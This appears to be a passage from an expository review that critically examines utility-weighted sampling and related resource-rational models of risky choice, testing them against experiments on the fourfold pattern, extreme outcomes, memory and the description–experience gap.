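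Nobandegani and colleagues also claim to explain a second fourfold pattern, which the economist Harry Markowitz described in 1952 and which depends on the size of the payoff. When the chance of the gain or loss is low and the sums are small, people prefer the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. When the sums are large, both preferences reverse. For example, most people would rather have a sure $1 million than a 10% chance of $10 million, but would rather risk a 10% chance of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for certain. The model again uses two samples, with a logarithmic utility curve that Scholten and Read fitted to people's choices in 2014. The curve is almost straight for small sums and very flat for large ones.

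The number two is crucial. Suppose utility equals money and a person must choose between a 10% chance of $100 and $10 for sure. Winning the gamble is $90 better than taking the sure amount, and losing is $10 worse.

1. With s = 2, the formula makes winning come to mind 49.2% of the time and losing 50.8% of the time.
2. If both samples are wins, the person takes the gamble. If both are losses, the person takes the sure $10.
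3. About half the time there is one of each. Under utility-weighted sampling, the weighted differences would be exactly +1 and −1, and the person would toss a coin.
4. In the newer model, each weighted difference is ±1/√(1 + 1/(|Δ|·√s)), which is slightly closer to 1 for the larger difference. The win counts for 0.996 and the loss for 0.966, so the gamble wins every time.

The person therefore declines the gamble only when both samples are losses, and takes it 1 − 0.508² = 74% of the time. With one sample or three, a tie is impossible and the preference for the gamble disappears. The table gives the chance of taking the gamble for this example and two variants. Nobandegani and colleagues use the same power curve for gains. The last column applies their logarithmic curve to a choice with smaller stakes, between a 10% chance of $10 and $1 for sure.

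| Samples | $100 gamble, utility equal to money, ties split at random | $100 gamble, utility equal to money | $100 gamble, power curve | $10 gamble, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 74% | 63% | 65% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% | 35% | 38% |
| 4 | 49% | 68% | 52% | 56% |

People like long shots of this kind, but the model prefers them only when the number of samples is even. With one or three samples and either of the published utility curves, it clearly prefers the sure amount. Both fourfold patterns therefore depend on how the model breaks ties, except for the part of Markowitz's pattern that involves large sums, which comes from the utility curve. On the logarithmic curve, $10 million is worth only about a fifth more than $1 million, so the model takes the sure million almost every time, whatever the number of samples.

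People might really go with the more extreme outcome when the evidence is evenly split, but in the model they do so by only a tiny margin. With one win and one loss, the person estimates that the $100 gamble is better by 28 cents. A few dollars of noise in that estimate would make the decision almost a coin toss, and the noise Lieder and colleagues fitted would be about $17 on this scale.

The tie also explains why the model appeared so insensitive to a wrong guess of s. A person who expects 200 million samples but draws two, the hundred-million-fold error that Nobandegani and colleagues considered, gives the win and the loss in this example weights that differ by only about three millionths. That difference still decides every tie, so the person takes the gamble 75% of the time. The number of samples the person draws matters much more, since a single extra sample lowers the figure from 74%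 to 49%.

Nobandegani and three colleagues later argued in *On Robustness* that rationality should include robustness. They define a model as robust if miscalculating its parameters has little effect on its performance. Their 2018 model meets this standard under only one of the two meanings of s.

Nobandegani and colleagues predict that someone who draws a single sample will behave much like someone who draws very many. The calculation gives the same result, because ties are impossible with one sample and rare with very many. But it also implies that neither would show the fourfold pattern in probability.

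### Common ratios and intransitive choices

The common-ratio effect also comes from Allais's work. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, only 20% of participants preferred an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities by the same number divides the difference in expected utility by that number too, so under expected utility theory it should not change anyone's preference.

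Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that utility-weighted sampling, with values fitted to the Technion data, does not reproduce the common-ratio effects that Starmer and Sugden observed in 1989. The model always chose the gamble with the higher expected value. *A Unified, Resource-Rational Account of the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Dubé, 2021) claims that sample-based expected utility explains both the common-ratio effect and the Allais paradox. Its simulation of 100,000 participants, with two samples each, matched people's choices much more closely than the results of Lieder and colleagues did.

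These results also depend on the tie. The table shows their simulated figures for two samples next to exact calculations for one and three samples, using the same utility curve.

| Choice | People | One sample | Two samples | Three samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais, z = 0: share choosing Lottery 1 | 83% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| Allais, z = $2,400: share choosing Lottery 1 | 18% | 54% | 29% | 56% |
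| 20% of $4,000 over 25% of $3,000 | 65% | 51% | 72% | 51% |
| 80% of $4,000 over a sure $3,000 | 20% | 53% | 28% | 54% |

With one or three samples, neither preference reverses, and the small differences that remain go in the wrong direction. With two samples, ties are possible. When z is $2,400, a tie can occur because one sample gives Lottery 1 a small advantage and the other gives it a loss of $2,400. The loss is larger, so the tie goes to Lottery 2. When z is zero, the largest possible difference is a win of $2,500 for Lottery 1, so most ties go to Lottery 1. This resembles Lieder and colleagues' explanation, in which the pair of outcomes with the largest difference sways the choice, but here the size of the difference has this effect only when the samples are evenly split.

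Nobandegani and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment as evidence that deliberation changes people's biases. By their summary, people with little time avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, but shift towards the fourfold pattern when they have more time. The model produces such a shift when it goes from one sample to two. With the power curve, the chance of taking the $100 gamble rises from 39% to 63%. A third sample would undo the shift, so the experiment supports the model only if people who deliberate tend to stop after an even number of samples.

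The other failure that Lieder and colleagues acknowledge is that their model doesn't reproduce circular preferences. In 1969 Tversky found that some people usually preferred one gamble to a second and the second to a third, but also the third to the first. The noise-free counting rule can't produce such a circle, because it follows expected value and expected values can always be ranked from highest to lowest. Even with noise, the simulations for Tversky's gambles always chose the gamble with the higher expected value.

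Lieder and colleagues trace both failures to the way the model treats probabilities. Tversky's participants seem to have paid little attention to small differences in probability, and Starmer and Sugden's results suggest that people distort stated probabilities whatever the payoffs are. In utility-weighted sampling, only payoffs can make an outcome's weight differ from its probability. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a separate distortion of probabilities, as prospect theory already does with its decision weights.

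## Testing the models on choices learned from experience

People who learn a gamble's odds by playing it can rely only on the outcomes they remember, so they plausibly decide by sampling from memory. Lieder and colleagues model these choices with the version of utility-weighted sampling that estimates each option separately, with the average outcome so far as the reference value. They test this model mainly on experiments by the psychologists Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch.

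### Even odds and extreme payoffs

In 2014 the three psychologists published four experiments on choice, which also appear in Madan's doctoral thesis, *The influence of reward value on memory and decision making* (2014). In the first, participants chose between pictures of coloured doors. One door always gained 20 points, and another gained either 40 or nothing, with equal probability. Two more doors had the same amounts as losses. In half of the 240 trials, participants chose between the sure door and the risky door for gains, or between the two for losses. The other trials either paired a gain door with a loss door, to check that participants were paying attention, or showed a single door, so that everyone kept seeing each door's outcomes.

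Over the last three of the five blocks, 22 of the 28 participants took the risky door more often for gains than for losses. People usually do the opposite when they read the odds. Ludvig and Spetch found both patterns in the same participants in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*.

To explain this result, the experimenters proposed that the best and worst outcomes in a session count for too much, which they called the extreme-outcome rule. Rarity can't explain it because the odds are even. If an outcome's decision weight depended only on how its probability compared with that of the alternative, winning 40 and winning nothing would count equally. The curved utilities of prospect theory can't explain it either, because they make a gain of 40 worth less than twice a gain of 20, which favours the sure gain.

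In the first experiment, however, both risky doors could pay zero, so zero came up twice as often as either a gain of 40 or a loss of 40. People might also treat zero as a special number. The second experiment removed both problems by using sure amounts of 25 and risky amounts of 5 or 45. The difference between gains and losses persisted in 29 of 34 participants.

The other two experiments changed the other doors on offer. When some doors could gain or lose 80, people no longer took reliably more risks for gains than for losses with the original doors, whose outcomes were no longer the best and worst. When every outcome was between 0 and 80, people mostly avoided a door that gave either 0 or 40, because 0 was now the worst outcome. They were more willing to open one that gave either 40 or 80.

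Utility-weighted sampling explains the first result because outcomes further from the average payoff come to mind more often. A participant who always picks the gain on the attention checks averages about 6.7 points a trial. A win of 40 is 33.3 points from that average and a zero is 6.7 points away, so the win comes to mind five times as often as the zero, or 83% of the time. The loss of 40 is 46.7 points away and comes to mind 87.5% of the time.

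How much this affects choice depends on the number of samples. The table gives the calculated probability of taking the risky door if there is no noise.

| Samples | Risky gain | Risky loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 13% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% |
| 4 | 48% | 41% |
| 5 | 40% | 49% |

The effect shrinks because the importance weights give a remembered zero five times the weight of a remembered win, so with four samples a single zero outweighs three wins. With five samples, the noise-free model predicts slightly more risk-taking for losses, which is the wrong direction.

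Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to the final block of all four experiments. The fitted model draws two samples, with noise equal to 65% of the range of outcomes. The correlation between predicted and observed choices was 0.73 across the 14 conditions. They report that the model reproduces the main effects, including the weaker effect for the original doors when larger payoffs are present. In the model, this weakening depends on the noise, because adding the larger payoffs doubles the range and so halves the scaled difference between 40 and 0, while the noise stays the same.

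But noise of 65%, which is 52 points in the first experiment, is very large. If it affected each payoff once, a person would prefer a sure loss of 20 to a sure gain of 20 about 29% of the time.

### Memories of the best and worst outcomes

The same three psychologists repeated the task with memory tests at the end, first with gains and losses and then with every outcome raised by 40 points. Participants saw each door again, reported the first outcome that came to mind, and then judged what percentage of the time the door had led to each outcome.

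Lieder and colleagues fitted the number of samples (four) and the noise (5% of the range) to people's choices, then used the same values to predict the memory results, so the memory results are a harder test of the model than the choices are. In the table, "extreme" means the best or worst outcome of the session. The first-recall figures exclude people who named an outcome that the door never paid.

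| Risky door | Extreme outcome recalled first: people | Extreme outcome recalled first: model | Extreme outcome's judged frequency: people | Extreme outcome's judged frequency: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40 or 0 | 67% | 83% | above the other outcome's | 65% |
| −40 or 0 | 83% | 88% | above the other outcome's | 71% |
| +80 or +40 | 61% | 88% | the same as the other outcome's | 70% |
| 0 or +40 | 94% | 90% | above the other outcome's | 73% |

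The published article swaps the labels on the model's two sets of figures, apparently by mistake. In the model, an outcome's chance of coming to mind first is its sampling probability, which is 83% for the gain of 40. The judged frequency comes from weighted samples, so it must be closer to the true 50%. With four samples, the formula gives 65%.

The model correctly predicts which outcome people more often recalled first for all four doors. Its predictions are least accurate for the door that paid 80 or 40, where people recalled the 80 first only 61% of the time and did not overestimate its frequency.

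The model also does not predict that nearly half of the participants in the first experiment would correctly report even odds. Without noise, a person with four samples could only estimate the frequency of the 40-point gain as 0%, 6%, 17%, 38% or 100%, so the participants who answered correctly must have reached their answer in some other way. Yet they too tended to recall the extreme outcome first (73% named the loss of 40, and 9% named zero), and they took the risky door 45% of the time for gains and 38% for losses. An outcome can therefore come to mind too readily even when a person knows how often it occurs.

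People's answers on the memory tests also correlated with their choices. Madan reports that people who recalled the 40-point gain first took more risks for gains (a correlation of 0.31), and people who recalled the 40-point loss first took fewer risks for losses (−0.44). These correlations control for the outcomes each person had received. They fit the idea that memory drives choice, but the tests came after the choices, and people who like a risky door may also dwell on its wins. The first set of experiments left open another explanation, in which an extreme outcome changes a door's learned value too much when it occurs. A person who learned this way could choose by comparing two running averages, without recalling any particular outcome.

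### Judging how often extreme events happen

Lieder and colleagues also ran their own study of events outside the laboratory. They recruited 100 people online and asked them how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants also rated how extreme each event was, from 0 to 100. Two of the events were attention checks, such as being elected president. Excluding these and the 22 people who failed at least one of them left 37 events and 78 participants.

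The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency relative to the official figure, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The average estimate was about 160 times the true number for murder, which had the highest extremity rating (93), and about ten times the true number for suicide. People underestimated the frequency of the five least extreme events, which included headaches and traffic tickets, though three of these errors were small enough to be due to chance.

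However, the more extreme events were also rarer (a correlation of −0.67), and people tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, whatever the numbers refer to. If the correlation between frequency and overestimation were about −0.69, rarity alone could explain the whole 0.46 correlation between extremity and overestimation. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that further experiments must separate the effects of extremity and rarity. To show that extremity matters independently of rarity, they rely on the door experiments, where the odds were even.

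The size of the errors is also hard to explain by utility-weighted sampling. To overestimate murder 160-fold while judging headaches about correctly, people would need to place murder at least 160 times as far from the reference value as headaches, but they rated it less than five times as extreme. Ratings need not be proportional to utilities, which is why Lieder and colleagues used rank correlations, but news coverage and the general tendency to overestimate small numbers probably explain much of an error that large.

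### How a memory can be stronger before anyone recalls it

In *Rationalizing subjective probability distortions*, Srivastava and Vul raise a more basic objection to the 2014 version of utility-weighted sampling, among other theories. They argue that people cannot know what a memory contains until they have retrieved it, so the utility of a past outcome cannot determine which memory they retrieve.

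They solve this by moving the bias to the moment when the memory forms, when the person has just experienced the outcome and can compare it with what they expected. In their model, an event that is more surprising than usual leaves a stronger memory, and the chance of retrieving it later grows exponentially with the excess surprise. Very good and very bad outcomes also tend to be surprising, so a mind that favours surprising memories will usually favour extreme ones too.

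Srivastava and Vul tested the link between surprise and memory with 30 students, who had to find the "special" flag in each of six sets of four by trial and error. Occasionally, after a student had picked a set's special flag several times, the game made a different flag special. An hour later, the students recognised the flags involved in these switches perfectly, and faster than other special flags. Flags have no payoffs of their own, so this is evidence that surprise strengthens memory even when little is at stake, but it does not show that utility strengthens memory.

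In a second experiment, students bet on simulated football matches between clubs and then on matches between national teams made up of the clubs' players. Srivastava and Vul estimated how much each kind of club result influenced the later bets of 54 students. Improbable results had the most influence, and moderately probable results had almost none. But highly probable results also had too much influence, and it's hard to see why anyone would find them surprising.

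In the version of the door experiments without zeros, all four risky outcomes were about equally common, so a memory that favoured only infrequent events would not have favoured the 45-point outcomes over the 5-point ones. Surprise can explain the result of that version only if it depends on how far an outcome is from what the person expected.

The two models also differ in what happens after retrieval. Lieder and colleagues' decision-maker corrects for the oversampling, which it can do because it knows a memory's utility once the memory comes to mind. Srivastava and Vul's model has no such correction, so recalling more memories does not reduce the bias.

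### The utility-weighted learning rule

In their 2018 article, Lieder and colleagues answer the objection with a learning rule that also strengthens memories at the time of the experience. Each option a is linked to each of its outcomes o with a strength w(a, o), which starts at zero. After each choice, the rule works as follows.

1. Subtract the expected payoff from the utility of the outcome received. The result is the prediction error, PE = u(o) − ū, where ū is a running average over all trials, whichever option the person chose.
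2. Add α·|PE| to the link between the chosen option and the outcome. The sign of the error makes no difference, so a pleasant surprise strengthens a link as much as an equally large disappointment.
3. Reduce all of the chosen option's links by a fraction γ, which represents forgetting.
4. Move the expected payoff towards the outcome by adding η·PE to it.
5. At the next decision, let each of an option's outcomes come to mind in proportion to the strength of its link. Draw s outcomes for each option, correct them with importance weights, and choose the option with the higher estimate.

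Suppose the expected payoff has settled at 6.7 points, α is 1 and there is no forgetting. Someone opens the risky gain door 20 times and gets ten wins of 40 and ten zeros. The wins add 10 × 33.3 = 333 to their link, and the zeros add 10 × 6.7 = 67 to theirs. The win then comes to mind 333/400 = 83% of the time, as utility-weighted sampling requires. An outcome's link grows in proportion to how often it occurs times its distance from the expected payoff, so a person doesn't need to know an outcome's utility before recalling it. Lieder and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to be tested, that dopamine, which signals prediction errors in the brain, could drive this process.

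The rule answers the objection only for outcomes that a person has experienced. A player of Russian roulette cannot learn from the fatal outcome, and a motorcyclist who has never crashed has formed no link between riding and disaster. Memories of the catastrophes that motivated utility-weighted sampling would have to come from other people's experience or from imagination, and the rule does not determine how strong those memories would be.

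### Fitting the rule to the door experiments

The learning model has seven adjustable parameters: α, γ, η, the number of samples, the noise, the expected payoff at the start and the share of random choices. α has no effect, because every link starts at zero and grows in proportion to α. Doubling α doubles all the links and leaves the recall probabilities unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine α, so a fitted value of 9 does not support Lieder and colleagues' interpretation that more motivated participants learned faster.

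When fitted block by block to the first four door experiments, the model reproduces the gradual separation between gains and losses. But the fitted share of random choices is 64%, so sampling accounts for only about a third of the model's choices, and most of the behaviour remains unexplained. The fitted number of samples is one. Without noise or forgetting, a person who drew one sample would take the risky gain 83% of the time and the risky loss 13% of the time. Including the random choices changes those figures to 62% and 37%, which makes the effect smaller but keeps its direction.

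Other fitted values are implausible descriptions of people. The forgetting rate is 37.5% each time a person opens a door, so about three-quarters of a link's strength typically comes from the last three times. The starting expectation is three times the range of outcomes, or 240 points in an experiment where nobody could win more than 40.

Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not predict one result. When larger payoffs were present, people took somewhat more risks for losses than for gains with the original doors. This may not matter much, since the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

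They also fitted the learning model to the choices in the experiments with memory tests, then used it to predict the memory results. This time they found no random choices and no forgetting. The predictions were closer to people's answers than those of the basic model. The model also reproduced the link between memory and choice. The correlation between the judged frequency of the 40-point loss and risk-taking for losses was −0.44 in the simulation and −0.48 in people.

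But the starting expectation in this fit is 560 points, so the first outcome of the session would be at least 520 points from what the person expected. It would leave a trace more than ten times as strong as a later win of 40 usually does, and without forgetting, that trace would never fade. Madan found no relation between the first outcome people experienced and what they later remembered, so their memories probably did not form this way.

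Lieder and colleagues say that the model "correctly predicted" that people overestimate the frequency of the 80-point gain, with a simulated figure of 56%. In the experiment, people judged that gain and the 40-point alternative to be equally frequent, so the correct prediction would have been no bias.

### The Technion problems

The Technion competition also had a contest for repeated choices learned from experience. Lieder and colleagues tested the learning model on this contest as they had tested the basic model on stated odds, again with 60 problems to predict. The table uses the same measures.

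| Model | Mean squared deviation | Typical error, in percentage points | Agreement with people's preference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved instance-based learning | 0.0060 | 8 | 86% | 0.89 |
| Explorative sampler with recency | 0.0066 | 8 | 86% | 0.89 |
| Normalised reinforcement learning | 0.0087 | 9 | 84% | 0.84 |
| Utility-weighted learning | 0.0120 | 11 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 0.0263 | 16 | 66% | 0.51 |

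The learning model identifies the more popular option more often than any of its rivals, but the percentages it predicts are less accurate than those of three rivals. The explorative sampler, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, did better than every entry in the contest. Lieder and colleagues describe their model as "not significantly worse" than this baseline (p = 0.1). This description is generous, because their model's deviation is nearly twice as large and was measured on only 60 problems. The instance-based model, which other researchers improved after the contest, is significantly more accurate than the learning model.

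The fit is much more believable here than for the door experiments, with only 12% of choices treated as random. But the better models don't use utility-weighted memory. One, the explorative sampler, also bases choices on small samples of past outcomes, but it gives extra weight to recent outcomes instead of extreme ones. Another, normalised reinforcement learning, doesn't recall individual outcomes. The contest therefore gives some support to the idea that people rely on a few past outcomes, but little to the idea that they favour extreme ones.

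The problems were not designed to test that idea. Participants saw them one after another, whereas the door experiments mixed gains and losses. The model implies that mixing matters. If someone faced only the two gain doors, the average outcome would be 20, and a win of 40 and a zero would be equally far from it, so neither would come to mind too often. Other experimenters who kept gains and losses apart found the usual pattern of more risk-taking for losses.

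### Delays and early experience

The effect of extreme outcomes on choice lasts for days after learning. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* (Guo, Simonsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 277 people. Participants learned to choose between options such as a sure 25 points and an even chance of 5 or 45, for both gains and losses. They made further choices without feedback after delays of up to seven days. By the end of learning, every group took more risks for gains than for losses, and this difference persisted across the delays.

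The learning rule predicts this persistence because links change only when a person chooses an option and sees the result, so a week away from the task leaves them unchanged. But the rule does not explain why Guo and colleagues also found that people became slightly more cautious after any delay, for both gains and losses.

*Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether early outcomes have a lasting influence. In one experiment with 192 students, one door paid 0 or 40 and another paid 40 or 80. For some participants, the extreme outcomes (0 and 80) came up 80% of the time in the first block and 20% in the third. For others the order was reversed, and a third group had even odds throughout. In the last two blocks, when everyone had even odds, all three groups took the higher-paying risky door about 20 percentage points more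 often than the lower-paying one. The early odds had no detectable effect by then, which is further evidence against first impressions as strong as those in the 560-point fit.

The early range of outcomes did have a lasting effect. In another experiment, with 390 participants, Ludvig and colleagues added a door that came in two versions, one paying 45 or 55 points and the other 5 or 95. The wider version affected people's other choices only if they met it at the start. Both versions average 50 points, so the choice between them should barely change the reference value. Utility-weighted sampling could explain an effect of range, since a wider range makes noise more important, but nothing in the model makes an early range matter more than a later one.

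### Experiments that contradict the model

In the original door experiments, the best and worst outcomes were also the ones furthest from the average. Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, separated these two properties. Their participants chose between a sure 50 points and an even chance of 10 or 90, where 10 was always the worst outcome and 90 the best. The other options paid small amounts for one group, so 90 was further from the average than 10, and large amounts for the other group, so 10 was further.

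If distance from the average determines what comes to mind and this drives choice, the first group should have gambled more. If anything, it gambled less. The memory tests did fit the model's measure of extremity, as people tended to report the outcome further from the average first and to judge it more frequent.

This result is strong evidence against the one-sample version that Lieder and colleagues fitted to the door experiments, but much weaker evidence against a version with two or more samples. In the stronger version of the experiment, the average outcome would have been about 36 points for the first group and 72 for the second if everyone took the better option on the attention checks. Without noise, a person who drew one sample would gamble 68% of the time in the first group and 23% in the second, a difference the experiment would almost certainly have detected. With two samples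 the figures are 46% and 40%, and with four they are 61% and 64%.

The results of a second experiment by Holwerda and Newell count against both accounts of extremity. They added a pair of options that could pay 0 or 100, so that none of the outcomes of interest was the best or worst. People still took more risks with high-value options than with low-value ones, which the extreme-outcome rule does not predict. The effect was also not detectably larger when the risky options' outcomes were 30 points apart than when they were 10 apart, even though the wider spread put one outcome much further from the centre than the other.

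The size of the payoffs also affects people's choices, although the model predicts that it should not. In *Magnitude and incentives*, Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell (2017) repeated the first door experiment with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The table shows how many percentage points more often people took the risky option for gains than for losses.

| Largest gain or loss | Points only | Points worth money |
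|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 4,000 | −1.9 | −11.5 |

When the payoffs were largest in points and paid in real money, people took more risks for losses than for gains, as they do when the odds are stated. The amount of money cannot explain that reversal, because Konstantinidis and colleagues paid 0.1 cents a point in the first three conditions but 0.01 cents in the last. A gain shown as 400 points at the first rate and one shown as 4,000 points at the second were both worth 40 cents.

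Lieder and colleagues divide every outcome by the range, so their model makes the same predictions for all four rows. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest combining a bias towards extreme outcomes with a utility curve that flattens as payoffs grow. This curve would have to apply to the number of points people see, because a curve for money would treat the last two conditions alike.

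## Explaining why rare outcomes sometimes count too little

People who learn from experience can give extreme outcomes too much weight, but they usually give rare outcomes too little, even when those outcomes are large prizes or losses. Utility-weighted sampling brings extreme outcomes to mind more often than they occur, so it cannot by itself explain why people sometimes neglect a rare prize or disaster.

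### Described and experienced odds

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied six choices between two gambles, giving each of 100 students three of the choices. Half the students read the payoffs and the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew an outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked at no cost before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

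The table shows how many students chose the option with the rare outcome.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Odds described | Odds experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for sure | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 for sure | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% |
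| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

In all six problems, the students who pressed buttons chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to the students who read the odds. The two groups' choice rates differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the one with a 20% chance of 4. Psychologists call this pattern the description–experience gap.

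### Too few observations

Many of the students never saw the rare outcome. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of not appearing in seven draws. Of the 25 students offered a 10% chance of 32, 18 never saw the prize. We would expect only 12 if each had drawn seven times from that button. Perhaps students who saw only zeros gave up sooner.

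Across many small samples, the average frequency of a rare event matches its true probability. But most people see the event too rarely and a few see it far too often, as with the motorcyclists who imagined ten rides each. In the experiment, 78% of the students' samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

When students had seen a rare good outcome at least as often as expected, they chose the option that offered it 58% of the time, compared with 23% when they had seen it less often. Students who read the odds of the same three gambles chose that option 59% of the time on average. The comparison is rough, since the 58% comes from only 19 choices and includes students who saw the outcome more often than expected. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between students who read the odds and those who learned by seeing outcomes came from which outcomes the second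 group happened to see.

The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted more final choices (75%) than those in the first half (59%). Relying on recent outcomes has much the same effect as drawing fewer outcomes.

### Samples from the world and samples in the mind

Hertwig and colleagues counted people's observations of the world, whereas the samples in utility-weighted sampling are recalled or imagined. A rare outcome can be missed at either stage. Someone who has never observed a prize has no memory of it to recall, whatever the sampling distribution. Even after seeing the prize exactly 10% of the time, a person who recalls three outcomes at random when deciding will leave it out 73% of the time.

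Utility-weighted sampling makes the second kind of omission much less likely. In the choice between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, a person who recalls three outcomes at their true frequencies takes the gamble 27% of the time. Under the many-sample optimum, the prize makes up half of the recalled outcomes on average, and the person takes the gamble 50% of the time. Without noise, this figure is at least 50% for any number of samples. The theory's explanation of why only 20% of the students took the gamble therefore has to rely on the prizes they never saw.

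Some evidence suggests that people recall individual outcomes in such tasks. In *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience* (2025), participants observed the outcomes of two lotteries and were then told to disregard some of them. Their preferences changed substantially, which would be hard to explain if they had kept only a running average for each lottery. However, their judgments of how often outcomes had occurred were generally accurate, so the experiments offer little support for a strong memory bias.

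People who can choose what to observe may look at rare outcomes too often. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which 180 participants saw how many customers had given a product each number of stars. They could click on a star level to see a score from it, and had to estimate the average score. In the skewed distributions, they made 11–12% of their clicks on the rarest level, which accounted for 1% of ratings. Some of these clicks may have been sensible exploration, since a participant with ten clicks who looked at every level once would make 10% of them on the rarest.

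The participants also partly corrected for the oversampling. Their estimates were closer to the true average than the scores they had seen were, but still missed it by about 9%. Importance weights make a similar correction, but the participants could see the true proportions. A person deciding from memory would have to supply those too.

### Whether people underweight what they have fully observed

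A preference for a sure 3 over a 10% chance of 32 does not prove that someone underweights the 10%. The person may simply get less than ten times as much utility from 32 as from 3. Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, make this objection to early studies of the gap, and add another about averaging over people. (They later published the research as *Experience and rationality under risk* (2020).)

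Suppose everyone treats a 10% chance as if it were 12%, and a 20% chance as if it were 18%. Each person draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. If half of them see no prize and half see one, the first half give the prize a weight of 0%, and the second half, who saw it in 20% of their draws, give it 18%. The average is 9%, which looks like underweighting of the 10% chance, even though these people overweight 10% chances.

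Aydogan and Gao designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They first measured each of 89 students' utility for money, using gambles with stated odds. They then offered each student a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, set so that someone with the same utility curve who weighted probabilities correctly would find the two equally good. Anyone who chose the sure amount therefore gave the gamble's better outcome less weight than its probability. One group read the odds, while the other drew all 20 balls from an urn, one at a time without replacement, so what they saw matched the true probabilities exactly.

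The group that drew the balls did not significantly over- or underweight chances of 5% or 10%, but did underweight a 20% chance. The group that read the odds leaned towards overweighting the 5% and 10% chances. Aydogan and Gao conclude that experience weakens the usual overweighting of small probabilities but does not reverse it.

The evidence against underweighting is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The analysis included only 43 students from the experience group, and Aydogan and Gao's calculation for the 10% chance favours underweighting over overweighting by about nine to one. The result for the 20% chance may not be due to rarity, since 36 of the 43 also underweighted a 50% chance, as did 38 of the 45 who read the odds.

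The students also had pen and paper, and more than half of the experience group took notes. That was a sensible way to rule out forgetting, but students with notes don't have to rely on whichever outcomes come to mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about errors in observation than about the mental sampling in Lieder and colleagues' theory.

Other evidence also suggests that people who avoid a rare prize may not be underweighting it. In an experiment in *When jackpot misleads* (2025), participants chose the better of two options less often when the worse one paid a large reward 10% of the time than when it paid more regularly. If they had simply underweighted the large reward, they should have found that option easy to reject.

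### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

Mason and colleagues tested rarity and extremity together in an experiment with 250 students, and excluded nine of them for failing attention checks. As in the earlier door experiments, the students chose between a sure door and a risky one, for both gains and losses. For one group, the rare outcome was a gain or loss of 40, the best or worst outcome of the session. For the other group, the rare outcome was zero, in the middle of the range.

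The sure door always paid the risky door's expected value. After each choice, the students saw what both doors had paid, so they could not miss an outcome by avoiding a door. The analysis used the last three of six blocks, by which time the students had seen each risky door pay out dozens of times.

The table shows how often participants chose the risky door, along with calculations for utility-weighted sampling and for a model that Mason and colleagues tested.

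| Risky door, and sure alternative | People | Three random memories | Three memories, extremes boosted | Utility-weighted, two samples | Utility-weighted, six samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% +40, 10% 0; or +36 | 91% | 73% | 84% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% −40, 10% 0; or −36 | 7% | 27% | 16% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% +40, 90% 0; or +4 | 24% | 27% | 28% | 71% | 36% |
| 10% −40, 90% 0; or −4 | 79% | 73% | 72% | 28% | 62% |

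People's choices in all four cases were consistent with underweighting rare outcomes, and the effect was only slightly weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme. When the rare outcome was the worse one, students took the risky door 79% of the time if that outcome was extreme and 91% if it was not. When the rare outcome was the better one, the figures were 24% and 7%.

The model that Mason and colleagues started from draws three past outcomes at random for each door and picks the door with the higher average. For the risky door in the first row, a single zero lowers the average to 26.7, below the sure 36, so the model takes that door only if all three outcomes are 40, which happens 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The model gives the same two percentages for both groups because an outcome's extremity doesn't affect how likely it is to be drawn.

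Mason and colleagues then boosted the chance of drawing an extreme outcome by 5%. If this means 1.05 times the outcome's true frequency, as assumed in the table, the groups differ by about 13 points, close to the 12 and 18 points in people. If it means five percentage points, the difference is 24 points. Either way, the boost describes a bias towards extremes, but the size of that bias is not derived from anything.

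Utility-weighted sampling does derive the size of the bias. The calculations in the last two columns leave out noise and use the average payoff as the reference value, which is about 0.8 points for the group with extreme rare outcomes and 7.2 for the other group. With two samples, the number that Lieder and colleagues fitted to the first set of door experiments, the model matches the first two rows well but predicts the wrong direction for the other two.

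With six samples, the model reproduces people's preferences in all four rows. In the third row, it recalls the rare win of 40 84% of the time, but it gives each recalled zero 49 times the weight of each recalled win, so one zero outweighs five wins. A rare outcome can therefore be recalled far too often and still count too little in the choice.

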